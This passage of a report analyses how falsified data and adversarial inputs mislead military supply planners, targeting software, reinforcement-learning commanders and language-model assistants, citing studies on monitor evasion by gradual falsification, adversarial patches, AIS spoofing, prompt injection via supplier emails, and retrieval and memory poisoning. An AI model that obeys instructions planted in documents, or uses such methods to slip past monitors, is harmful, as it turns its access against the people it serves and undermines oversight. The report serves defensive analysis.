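In the factory study, the false data affected only prices, so the factory could run every schedule the optimiser produced. False stock and demand figures are more dangerous in this respect because they change which plans appear possible, as with the trucks sent to an empty depot.

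The closest civilian parallel is restoring power after a blackout. Generators can't supply every neighbourhood at once, so planners choose which to reconnect first, giving more weight to hospitals and other critical users. In simplified form, they maximise Σ wᵢxᵢPᵢ, where wᵢ is the priority of neighbourhood i, xᵢ is 1 if they reconnect it and 0 if they don't, and Pᵢ is its forecast demand. Pᵢ also appears in the limits, because the power used has to match the power generated. If the forecasts are too low, the plan reconnects more than the generators can supply.

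Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, attacked such a plan through the weather data that feed the demand forecast. They changed only the few inputs with the most influence on the forecast, because widespread changes are easier to detect. Then they replayed the resulting plan against the true demand on a modified version of a standard 123-node test network. Some stages of the restoration became impossible, which could have left critical users without power. Either supply and demand could not balance, or generators would have had to change their output too quickly.

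Power companies often get weather data from outside services, and Chao and colleagues point out that these data lack rigorous cryptographic authentication. One version of their method is designed for an attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters but can query it and see its answers. A military supply forecaster may also use weather data, because cold and mud change how much fuel vehicles burn. However, an outsider would find it much harder to query a model on a classified network. Forecasters built on language models are similarly exposed to outside information, and *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that a single fake news article can change their forecasts.

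The comparison is limited because an electricity network must balance from moment to moment, whereas ammunition can wait on a truck and an artillery battery that receives too little can ration it. A supply plan with a false stock figure would therefore fail more slowly and give people more chances to improvise. However, military trucks can come under fire on the way to an empty depot, a danger the power company's trucks don't face. Both cases involve scarcity, since restoration planners work when the network has the least slack and an army relies most on its allocation software when there isn't enough to go round.

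### Planners that learn to route

Some newer planners use a neural network, trained on many practice problems, to produce a good route or truck load almost immediately instead of searching for the best plan in the usual way. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, attacked several such networks on three standard tasks. The tasks were finding a short tour through many stops, planning delivery rounds for vehicles of limited capacity, and choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. Each task had two or three competing goals.

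In the routing tasks, the attack moved the stops step by step in whatever direction made the network's solutions worse, and it produced hard problems for the networks tested. Even before the attack, networks trained on evenly scattered stops fell further behind a conventional solver as the layout grew less like their training examples. Retraining the networks on the hard problems helped.

For an army, the weakness on unfamiliar layouts is probably the more useful finding. Peacetime practice problems might spread units evenly across a map, while in a war units might crowd around the one railway junction that still works. An adversary could confront a learned planner with an unfamiliar layout by bombing a bridge, without falsifying anything.

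Liu and colleagues' attack carries over poorly to forged supply records. They let the attacker redesign the whole problem, however little the result resembles the original. A forger can change only a few entries, because other people know the real situation and would not believe, for example, that a brigade had moved 200 kilometres overnight. Liu and colleagues also test whether the network finds a good plan for the altered map, whereas a forger wants a plan that is excellent for the false map and bad for the real one. The best conventional optimiser is just as exposed to that, so replacing a learned planner with a conventional one would remove the learned planner's blind spots but would not make a false stock figure any less harmful.

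An older line of research, decision-focused learning, trains forecasters to produce good final decisions, with less concern for the accuracy of the forecasts. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ten such methods under two kinds of attack and proposed that the more robust models are those that reach good decisions while keeping their predictions close to the true values. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) expressed doubt that attacks on a finished model's inputs would transfer easily to this setting, because such attacks apply to classifiers with a fixed list of possible answers. The electricity studies weaken that argument because their targets were forecasters that output numbers, although none of those forecasters had decision-focused training.

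### Lowering an order without setting off the monitor

To delay more than one convoy, a forger has to keep submitting false figures, but many forecasting systems have a monitor, an automatic check that raises an alarm when the data stop matching the forecasts. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) examines how an attacker might get past such a monitor. It uses a simulated supermarket rather than a military system, but a quartermaster also has to decide how much to stock before knowing the demand.

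The supermarket's model treats each day's sales of a product as a random count around an underlying level. The level can drift up or down and follows a weekly cycle, and the model revises its estimate after every day's sales. On day 70, the manager must decide how many units to stock for the following Friday to Sunday. If d is the order, y the weekend's demand, p the selling price, c the cost and s the price for clearing leftovers, the expected profit is

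Ψ(d) = (p − c) Σ P(y > q) + (s − c) Σ P(y ≤ q), with both sums running from q = 0 to d − 1

Each unit ordered either sells for p or goes for s, and the formula adds up the chances of both. With genuine sales records, the best order was 136 units.

The paper's formula for the profit once demand is known appears to contain a misprint. When demand exceeds stock, it gives the profit as (p − c)y, which would count sales of goods the shop never had. It should be (p − c)d. Naveiro calculated the order from the expected-profit formula, which is consistent with the correct version, so the misprint probably didn't affect the results.

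To watch for trouble, the supermarket compares its model with an alternative one. Each day it calculates Hₜ, the probability that its own model gave to that day's sales divided by the probability that the alternative gave. A low Hₜ means that the model predicted the day badly. The monitor then combines recent days:

Vₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Vₜ₋₁)

The alarm goes off if Vₜ falls below a set threshold. Because the monitor multiplies the daily values together, it can catch a run of mildly odd figures as well as a single extreme one. One day at 0.7 means little, but seven in a row would bring V down to about 0.08.

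The attacker is an insider who knows the model, the profit formula, the true sales and the monitor. He can falsify the sales figures for the three weeks before the decision, and he wants the supermarket to order 116 units or fewer instead of 136. The paper describes this as a cut of at least 20 percent, but going from 136 to 116 cuts the order by about 15 percent. A 20 percent cut would mean ordering no more than 108.

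Naveiro compared two ways of hiding the fraud, both of which brought the order down to 116. The first makes the smallest overall change to the sales figures that achieves this. The second allows a larger total change but keeps the lowest value of V as high as possible. Only the first would have triggered the monitor, because the second lowered the recorded sales gradually over three successive weekends. After one slightly weak weekend, the model reduced its estimate of demand, so the next weak weekend was close to its new forecast.

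A large falsification can stay hidden because the monitor measures how far each day's figures depart from the model's current forecast, and a patient forger can shift that forecast first.

The paper's second example is an all-or-nothing decision like the one between units A and B. A company should buy an advertisement on a web page if it expects more than about 105 visits at a given time. Without tampering, the forecast was around 80. By adding a few fake visits in each of the last 20 periods, the insider raised the forecast above the threshold without a noticeable change in V.

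The supermarket case is close to data poisoning because the model updates its estimate of demand with each day's records. But the model's structure stays intact, and once accurate records return, they should correct the estimate without retraining. The harm lasts about as long as the falsification plus the time the estimate takes to recover.

Naveiro presents single worked examples without a success rate over many attempts, and leaves attackers with limited knowledge to later research. His insider also chooses all the false figures at once, knowing the whole sales history. Naveiro acknowledges that choosing them one period at a time would be more realistic, since a real forger would have to choose each figure without knowing future sales. The simulation also includes no physical stock count. If the records understate sales, they will show more stock than the shop holds, and a count would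 reveal the gap unless the forger had hidden that too. Reconciling records with counts also has limits, especially when units are moving.

Armies also keep more stock in reserve than supermarkets do. Under the formula above, the best order is the smallest quantity d for which the probability that demand is no more than d reaches (p − c)/(p − s). A shop with a thin margin and poor clearance prices will accept running out fairly often. An army considers running out far more harmful, so it would order enough for nearly the worst case and hold the excess over expected demand as safety stock. A 15 percent cut would remove part of that reserve but might do no visible harm for weeks, and the staff would discover the loss during the first heavy fighting.

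### Who can reach the records

All these attacks depend on someone being able to change the data, and many people and companies could change military supply data. In *Zero-Day Delivery*, a 2024 law journal article on hacking and military logistics software, Mohr notes that more than 100,000 companies and subcontractors work under contract for the US Department of Defense. He argues that attackers may target these companies at least as often as the military's own systems. Their contracts require "adequate security" for sensitive information and prompt notice of any breach, but the rules don't guarantee that a small supplier's stock figures are right.

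In Mohr's hypothetical example of input manipulation, an order that looks to a person like 10,000 gallons of fuel registers in the software as 10,000 short-range missiles. A basic check on item codes and quantities should stop that. A false but ordinary figure in the correct units, such as the entry of 90 for unit A, is harder to catch. Mohr expects that a person will have to confirm the movement of supplies, but this helps only if that person has an independent way to know how much unit A actually uses.

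Once a container is on a civilian train or ship, the army may know its position and arrival date only from the carrier's records. If the carrier's database updates the army's automatically, a false arrival date can enter a supply plan without any soldier typing it, and each further connection between databases carries it to more planners. The receiving system can check that an update came from the carrier and is in the right format, but usually not that the container is at the reported location.

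Russian military intelligence, the GRU, has targeted companies like these since 2022. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and 20 partner agencies, from 11 countries in all, describes a campaign by the GRU's unit 26165 against companies that help deliver aid to Ukraine. The unit has targeted dozens of organisations in 13 countries, across air, sea and rail transport. It also used victims' business relationships to target other organisations, and collected information on the people who coordinate transport.

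Once inside, the intruders looked for accounts with access to train schedules and shipping manifests. Those accounts held each aid shipment's sender, recipient, cargo, route, departure point and destination, the number of the train, plane or ship, and the container registration numbers. The unit also tried to access internet-connected cameras. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81 percent of the attempts were in Ukraine. Cameras near border crossings and rail stations would have let the unit watch the shipments arrive.

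The NSA and its partners describe this hostile intrusion as espionage. Their detailed list of the unit's techniques ends with collecting data and sending it out, and does not include altering shipment data. Among other changes, the intruders altered mailbox permissions and the login settings of accounts they had taken over, and they deleted event logs. It is unknown whether anyone also falsified a shipment record, and an investigator would need evidence like the deleted logs to find out.

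Stealing a manifest and changing one usually take different permissions. An account that can read a train schedule may have no authority to edit it, and the carrier may keep the master copy in a system the intruder never reached. But much military supply coordination still happens by email and spreadsheet, so an intruder who controls a transport coordinator's mailbox could send an amended manifest from a genuine address without access to the master copy. The advisory doesn't report that the unit did this.

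Stolen records would also give an adversary much of the knowledge needed to falsify records effectively. Naveiro's insider needed to know the true sales, and the forger in the two-unit example needed to know that A and B were nearly tied. Years of real manifests would show which quantities and delays look normal, and which depots send what to whom.

A spy has a good reason to leave the records alone, though. An altered manifest that sends a train to the wrong town is likely to prompt an investigation, which may close off a source that has produced intelligence for years. An intelligence service would probably take that risk only when delaying one shipment was worth more than continuing to read about all of them, such as just before an offensive.

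## How can false observations change which targets come first?

A program that ranks targets treats its observations as accurate, just as a supply planner does with its stock figures. A quartermaster can check those figures by sending someone to count the pallets, but targeting staff mostly see enemy launchers through cameras, radars and intercepted signals, and the enemy has some control over what these pick up.

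### How an item gets its place on the list

A simple program could rank targets by multiplying four numbers:

score = p × q × v × u

Here p is the probability that an object is really there, q the probability that its label is right, v its value to the commander's plan, and u its urgency, which rises if the target may soon move. Location decides whether the item can be on the list at all, because the position has to be precise enough to strike and far enough from hospitals and other protected sites. With invented figures, three targets might come out like this:

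| Target | p | q | v | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 1.5 | 10.80 |
| Command post | 0.90 | 0.70 | 12 | 1.0 | 7.56 |
| Truck park | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.42 |

Suppose the staff have aircraft for only one strike and plan to hit the launcher, which ranks first. If camouflage lowers the launcher's p to 0.6, its score falls to 7.2 and the command post moves ahead of it. An old time stamp on the sighting would also put the command post first, by lowering u to 1. If the classifier mistakes the launcher for a truck, the kind of error the TNO team tried to cause by poisoning, v drops to 4 and the score to 4.32. If a false position places the launcher next to a hospital, the launcher may come off the list until a lawyer has reviewed it.

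Detectors usually discard detections below a set confidence. With a cut-off at 0.5, slightly better camouflage would remove the launcher from the list. An analyst might ask why a launcher ranks second, but is unlikely to ask about one that isn't listed.

A false target can also waste effort. A decoy as convincing as the real launcher would also score 10.8, and the staff would have an even chance of using their one strike on it. Worse, a false observation may lead them to attack something protected, such as an ambulance, or their own side. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) gives a hypothetical, untested example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones.

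The staff also discover these errors in different ways. A damage assessment may show that a target was a decoy, and a missed launcher reveals its position when it fires. The staff may not learn that a target was an ambulance until people have died, and an adversary who wanted to discredit them might try to cause such a strike.

### A simulated commander with a doctored map

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) tested what an AI commander does when someone tampers with its observations. The team, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, used the strategy game StarCraft II with military symbols, maps modelled on real terrain, and weapon ranges scaled to resemble real equipment. The AI commander controls the Blue force, which has aviation, tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars and scouts. At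 each step it tells one of these groups to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map.

In the first scenario, TigerClaw, Blue attacks across a dry riverbed with only two workable crossing points. It earns 10 points for each unit that crosses and each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each retreat or loss. In the second, Blue defends Fort Irwin in California, and only kills and losses affect the score. In both scenarios, the opposing Red force follows a fixed script.

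The team trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays a very large number of games and shifts towards choices that earn more points. They used two standard methods, A3C and PPO. In A3C, many copies of the agent play in parallel and pool what they learn. PPO limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in a single update.

The attacker intercepts each observation x and passes on an altered version:

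x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L measures how far the agent's output is from the choice it would have made on honest data. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to nudge each input value to push the agent away from that choice, and ε is the size of the nudge. Calculating the gradient this way requires a complete copy of the agent's neural network, which the team assumed the attacker had.

In most cases the agents' median score fell steeply even at ε = 0.05 or 0.08. At ε = 0.1, over 100 games of TigerClaw, the PPO agent's aviation finished with 2 percent of its health, while Red's aviation kept 77 percent. Blue needs its aviation to win that scenario. In a game without false observations, Blue destroyed most of the Red force within the first 100 steps. Under attack, the agent kept sending its groups to parts of the map with no enemy.

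At Fort Irwin, the agent normally hunted down the attackers. When it received false observations, it retreated to the bottom of the map. Blue's casualties rose only slightly, but much more of Red survived, so a commander who judged the software by friendly losses alone might have thought it was working well.

Small changes were unreliable, and scores varied widely from game to game. Larger changes worked more consistently but were easier to see. The agent received a 256-by-256-pixel map image and a list of 287 values, such as each unit's type and health. When the changes were small, altering only the image did about as much damage as altering both, while altering only the values did little.

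One agent, the A3C agent on TigerClaw, kept most of its score even when ε exceeded 0.1, but it had played worse than the PPO agent to begin with. To test whether the training method explained this resistance, Dabholkar and colleagues trained another PPO agent for only 1 million steps, compared with about 40 million for the first, so that it scored about as poorly as the A3C agent. It was similarly resistant. They suggest that the attack works better on well-trained agents, because the weaker agents gave nearly the same answer for all observations close to the original.

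The A3C agent had trained for about 100 million steps but hadn't learned to play as well, so "partly trained" doesn't quite describe it. The case for its resistance is also fairly thin. The team tried 10,000 random alterations around one observation, but random changes to tens of thousands of pixels are weak evidence about the worst change an attacker could find. They also chose this attack over stronger ones they named because it needed little computation. Even if the resistance is real, an army gains little from a planner that is hard to mislead because its choices depend little on its observations.

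### From the game to a targeting staff

The game agent gives orders directly, with nobody checking them, whereas Maven has so far produced targets for people to review elsewhere. The agent also picks areas to attack instead of ranking individual targets, and it relies on one map, with no second source to check it against. The loss of 98 percent of Blue's aviation health is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen to a real air campaign.

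The agent most resembles a real military system in its input, a map with the forces already marked on it. This is closer to the shared picture on a headquarters screen than to raw drone video. An intruder who can edit that picture could simply move a symbol, which would mislead both the officers and the software and require no knowledge of the model. Faint changes like those the Purdue team used would matter mainly if people were looking at the same picture and the intruder didn't want them to notice.

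A real attacker may not need a copy of the model. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks designed for one learning method can greatly reduce the scores of agents trained with others, although the attacker has to interfere more often.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) assumes an attacker with even less access, who can read and alter what a team of game agents sees but can't access the model or observe the agents' actions. Teams in StarCraft often win by concentrating fire on the weakest enemy, which requires every agent to agree on which enemy that is. The attacker first trains a network to predict each agent's observations from its teammates', then looks for small changes to the observations that make these predictions as inaccurate as possible, so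 that the agents' views of the battle diverge.

In two of the six StarCraft scenarios, this attack did nearly as much harm as one with full access to the model. Across the study's tasks, observations from as few as 1,000 game steps could be enough to prepare it. But an attacker who could alter the observations without reading them did little more harm than random noise in half of the StarCraft scenarios. Andam and colleagues measured the teams' scores and didn't record which enemy each agent considered weakest. They also don't explain how the attacker gains access to the observations.

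Headquarters that share targets similarly need to agree on how to rank them. An attacker could disrupt their strikes by making their rankings differ, without pushing any particular target to the top. Both headquarters may then strike one launcher while each assumes that the other is dealing with the second.

### What an attacker needs outdoors

An enemy can change how its vehicles look without access to anyone's network. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether this would work in practice. They imagined an enemy hiding a valuable asset from AI software that searches camera images, radar images and intercepted radio traffic. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

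Keeping the model secret gave little protection in this test. The team trained a simple classifier on small photographs of things like cars, dogs and ships, and it identified 73 percent of them correctly. An attacker with a perfect copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to build a substitute, still cut it to 18 percent. But the photographs were very uniform, which may have made a good substitute easy to build, and the attacker could change every pixel digitally.

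The attack was much less effective in the outdoor test. The team designed colourful patches against three vehicle detectors, again with complete knowledge of each one. Patches added digitally to images reduced detection to nearly zero. The team then attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. The printed patches confused the detectors at low altitude, in some frames by making one Jeep look like two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which a military aircraft might watch.

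They add that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would fail once every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video, often enough to track a vehicle. That calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. But the patch stays on the same roof, and frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the detector could well miss the vehicle for much longer.

Crude methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones or better. In a simulation, placing metal corner reflectors about a foot wide, which bounce radar straight back, on vehicles lowered a radar detector's precision score from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on such images restored the score to 56, and bright reflections also attract attention. For intercepted speech, a sophisticated attack reduced the software's success at identifying speakers from 82 to 70 percent. Adding static reduced it to 56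 percent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate by too little for people to hear reduced it to 32 percent.

A patch is least likely to hide a vehicle when the camera is far away or at an angle the attacker can't predict, when the vehicle moves through varied terrain, and when the defender checks images at several scales or retrains the detector quickly.

The results of a more recent field test were somewhat more favorable to the attacker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patches and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres, above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. A patch of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on a car's roof lowered the detector's confidence that an object was there to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. In simulation, strips laid around the car cut confidence most, by about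 86 percent, but outdoors the roof patch did better. Training the patches on simulated bad weather didn't necessarily help.

Woo and Lee also assumed complete knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLO adapted to civilian cars. A car's score may still be above the detector's cut-off after falling to a third of normal. Their result suggests that RAND's limit of 30 metres is specific to its patches and camera, though 60 metres is still far below the 25,000 feet (about 7,600 metres) that RAND uses as a plausible operational altitude. Small, low-flying drones would be much more exposed.

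RAND's study also didn't test digital tampering, on the grounds that an enemy already inside the network could do more destructive things. But some intruders would surely prefer a quiet change to a destructive one. The attack in the StarCraft study was a quiet change, so RAND's scepticism doesn't apply to it.

The team also did not test decoys, which they left for future work. A decoy has to look like a launcher, but its builder doesn't need to know anything about the detector. It can also fool an analyst, whereas a colourful patch on a roof would probably make an analyst look more closely. In RAND's scenario people check every detection, so even decoys they recognise take up their time. At five minutes each, 100 decoys would occupy one analyst for more than eight hours. The defender can collect images of the decoys and retrain the detector on them, but until then the staff may have to ignore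 its alerts.

False navigation signals can also mislead a drone about its own position, so that it identifies a launcher correctly but reports the wrong coordinates. A planner that receives those coordinates may detect nothing wrong with the image or the label.

### The warships that were in port

On 18 and 19 June 2021, the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen stayed docked in Odessa, Ukraine, in view of a live webcam, while public tracking data showed them sailing from there to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The false positions appeared in the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity and position to avoid collisions.

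Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* found the same technical pattern in tracks from nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021. The analysts confirmed false positions for 15 by comparing the tracks with satellite images taken at the same time. On one day, AIS showed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships off Ireland, but the satellite image showed none of them.

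Someone clearly took care to make the tracks plausible, for example by placing most of them where warships would normally broadcast, so they weren't an ordinary error. Who did it and why are unknown, so it isn't certain that the tampering was hostile. According to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, some experts suspect Russia, but the data also contained apparently false tracks of two Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters.

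It is also unclear whether anyone transmitted a false radio signal. Todd Humphreys, quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2021), said it would be easy to fake a signal from HMS Defender and broadcast it around the Black Sea. But only stations on land, not satellites, reported the false tracks. A station in Gdynia, Poland, reported a ship near Kiel in Germany, more than 300 miles away and far out of range. That would make more sense if someone had inserted the positions into the data after reception, though stations close to the supposed ships reported some of the other false tracks.

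Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told the BBC that the military effect was limited because warships would never use AIS "in times of tension and war". But HMS Defender did use it a few days later, when it actually sailed through the disputed waters off Crimea and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. Global Fishing Watch thinks the ship was probably broadcasting to show that its passage was peaceful. A false track that day could have put it closer to the shore or shown it manoeuvring aggressively.

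No evidence has emerged that the false tracks reached a military planner. They could have reached one, since Palantir lists ships' identification broadcasts (AIS) among MetaConstellation's sources. Lord West also said navies use AIS mainly to follow the commercial ships they have to protect or track. A false position for a commercial ship might do more harm than one for a destroyer, because fewer people would know where the ship really was.

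### When more sensors help

The webcam and the satellites exposed the false warships because neither of them depended on AIS. A patch that hides a Jeep from a camera won't hide it from radar either. But the benefit of extra sensors also depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose that a program has three sensors and the adversary can fool any of them at some cost:

| Rule for listing a target | Sensors to fool to hide a real target | Sensors to fool to add a false one |
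|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three agree | 2 | 2 |
| All three agree | 1 | 3 |

A staff most worried about missing launchers will prefer the first rule and will see more decoys as a result. One more worried about striking a school by mistake has reason to require all three, at least before an attack. No rule works well against both hidden targets and false ones, but a program can use a loose rule to decide what analysts review and a strict one to decide what they may nominate as targets.

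Combining sensors can make matters worse if the sources aren't independent. Suppose the odds of a warship being at a certain spot are 1 to 9, and a sensor report is six times as likely if the ship is there as if it isn't. One report raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 percent. Three independent reports raise them to 216 to 9, or 96 percent. But if three databases have all copied one AIS broadcast, the correct probability is still 40 percent, and a program that treats them as independent will calculate 96 percent. If an adversary wrote the broadcast and would have sent it wherever the ship was, it provides no evidence of the ship's location, and the probability should stay at 10 percent.

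A single false ship track from the Automatic Identification System (AIS) could easily reach a planner through several seemingly separate sources, because public websites accept positions from volunteers and pass them on to other data providers and subscription services. Shaza Arif warns in *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025) that tampered data can impair the combined picture, and she recommends using different and independent types of sensor. Her article is an opinion piece for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, and gives no test results.

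Even independent sensors can fail together through ordinary error, as in the case Zhang and colleagues describe of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but two of the three failed to identify the woman crossing the road with her bicycle, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movements that it needed to predict that she would step in front of the car.

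The RAND team therefore recommends that software keep a continuous record of each object and match new detections to it, regardless of their labels. This should help against a patch that works only from certain angles, since the vehicle wouldn't vanish from the record every time the camera lost it. It could also make a false track more convincing, because each new position would be consistent with the previous one.

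A long enough record can also expose a false track. AIS tracking data showed the American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen entering the Baltic Sea on 23 September 2020. On 27 September, an apparently genuine broadcast placed it off Virginia, which it could not have reached from there in four days.

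## How can documents, connected tools and screens mislead a language-model planner?

A language-model assistant works mostly from text written by other people, such as supplier emails, field reports and web pages. Like a stock report, any of these can contain false information. They can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction. Whoever wrote that one document then has some control over what the assistant does with all the others.

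### Why the model can't separate orders from reading matter

A well-written database program fixes the command first and passes the data separately, so the database won't run anything typed into a part-number field as a command.

Language models have no such separation. The software joins the developer's standing instructions s, the user's request q and the documents d₁ to dₙ into one sequence. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, according to

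P(next token | s, q, d₁, …, dₙ, answer so far; θ)

Everything after the bar can affect the next token. Developers can train θ so that text in s usually outweighs text in d, and they can mark where the documents begin. Both measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but neither makes it impossible. A supply clerk knows that a supplier's email isn't an order from the commander, however the supplier phrases it, but the model has only learned tendencies to separate the two.

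In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, although they can fully prevent SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that a less privileged person can trick into using its privileges for them. OpenAI also admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

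### From a supplier's message to a changed order

Suppose a supply officer asks a language model to read 40 supplier messages, summarise the delays and list the five most urgent shortages. An intruder who controls one supplier's mailbox has sent a message that mixes ordinary delivery news with instructions to the model. If the model follows those instructions, it might leave out a delay that another supplier reported honestly, or rank a shortage of fuses seventh instead of second, which would take it off the list.

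The damage can last longer if the assistant has permission to edit delivery dates. An intruder without an account on the records system might then get the assistant to change the date of somebody else's shipment, and the next morning the forecaster and the optimiser would read the false date like any other record.

An instruction injected into one of 40 messages would do more harm than a lie in the same message. If a supplier lies about its own shipment, the officer can check by calling the carrier. An injected instruction can change how the model handles the other 39 messages, and checking those for errors would find none because they are honest. The officer could discover the problem by reading the original messages, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

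The intruder has to guess roughly what the officer will ask, because a passage meant to alter a ranking may have no effect if the officer only wants a translation.

### Retrieved documents

In a typical retrieval system, the software splits documents into passages, represents each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and gives the model the few passages closest to the question. An attacker's document therefore has to enter the collection, be among the closest passages, and change the answer:

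P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(effective | retrieved)

If the three factors were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.02 (invented figures), the attack would change one relevant answer in 500. Tests of a model's resistance to injection measure only the third factor. The first two depend on who can add documents to the collection and how the search works.

A planted document can also mislead a model without containing any instruction. If it states that a bridge can carry 60-ton tanks when the limit is 40 tons, a model that resists every injection may still repeat the false figure, because it is designed to base answers on retrieved documents.

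The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated set of approved procedures and guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An adversary would have to corrupt an approved document or get a false one approved. Planning staffs can't limit themselves to approved documents because they need same-day field reports. The Pentagon is also connecting more sources, which gives staff more ways to check a claim but also gives an adversary more places to plant a false one. Its data office's efforts cover 800 sources and reach about 3 million users, MeriTalk reported from another conference, where a senior official said leaders expect every office to share its data.

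Checking an assistant's claim may not help if the officer finds the same planted statement that misled the assistant. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public resources, such as Wikipedia and scientific collections.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper of that name, is the best-known attempt to place material where language models will find it. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network plants falsehoods, which is hostile tampering with public information, but its effect on language models is disputed. The findings below concern public chatbots, not military planners.

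Estimates of the output differ. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is almost 10,000 a day. Pulse Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, gives a figure of about 6,000 a day that year, which later rose to as many as 23,000.

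Researchers also differ in how confidently they describe the network's purpose. NewsGuard, quoted by Meduza (2025), concluded that it targets what chatbots retrieve "rather than … human readers". The researchers who named the practice "LLM grooming" wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) considers the intent almost certain.

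The strongest evidence of an effect is NewsGuard's test of ten leading chatbots, which repeated the network's falsehoods more than 33 percent of the time, according to The Japan Times. NewsGuard and DFRLab also found some chatbots citing the network's pages. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that the network's content was in Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, and found signs that language models had absorbed some of it.

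By contrast, researchers who tested four popular chatbots found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation, and concluded that there was little evidence for the grooming theory. The two tests used different sets of chatbots and questions, so the gap may be due more to the questions than to the network. If a story appears almost nowhere except on these sites, a chatbot that searches for it has little else to retrieve.

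Because the network only republishes material, a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have learned it directly from Russian state media. Citations are better evidence of the network's influence, since they show that chatbots have retrieved its pages for some answers. The evidence that its pages have influenced models through training is weaker. Developers could have trained on a page that appears in Common Crawl, but they may have filtered it out, and one copy of a claim among many may have had no effect on the model.

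The 5 percent figure shouldn't reassure a planning staff much, because the tests concerned claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. A staff may ask about one bridge or railway siding. There may be only two or three pages about it, and an adversary could have written one of them.

### Stored memory

Some assistants save notes or earlier conversations and load them into later sessions. For example, a planted passage in Monday's field report could get the model to save a note that a depot's figures are unreliable. On Thursday, the assistant may leave the depot out of a brief, even if nobody has retrieved the report since Monday or someone has deleted it, because the note is still saved.

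The effect persists, as with data poisoning, but the model's parameters haven't changed. Erasing the memory would repair the assistant, but someone would first have to suspect the memory, and erasing it would also remove anything useful the staff had taught the assistant.

A bad note can come from an honest mistake as well as from an enemy. An officer may have told the assistant in March that the depot's figures were unreliable, then forgotten to correct the note when the depot fixed them in April. An investigator would need a record of which document or person each note came from, and when, to tell a mistake from an attack. GenAI.mil users can keep their chat histories, but that alone doesn't mean the model reads old chats when it answers new questions.

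### Connected tools and other agents

A language model uses a tool by writing a structured request, such as one to search a database or send an email, which other software carries out. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection could let an attacker do anything that direct access to those tools would allow. ExecutiveGov describes experiments in which planted instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a connected Google Drive account, and others in which researchers hijacked a smart-home system.

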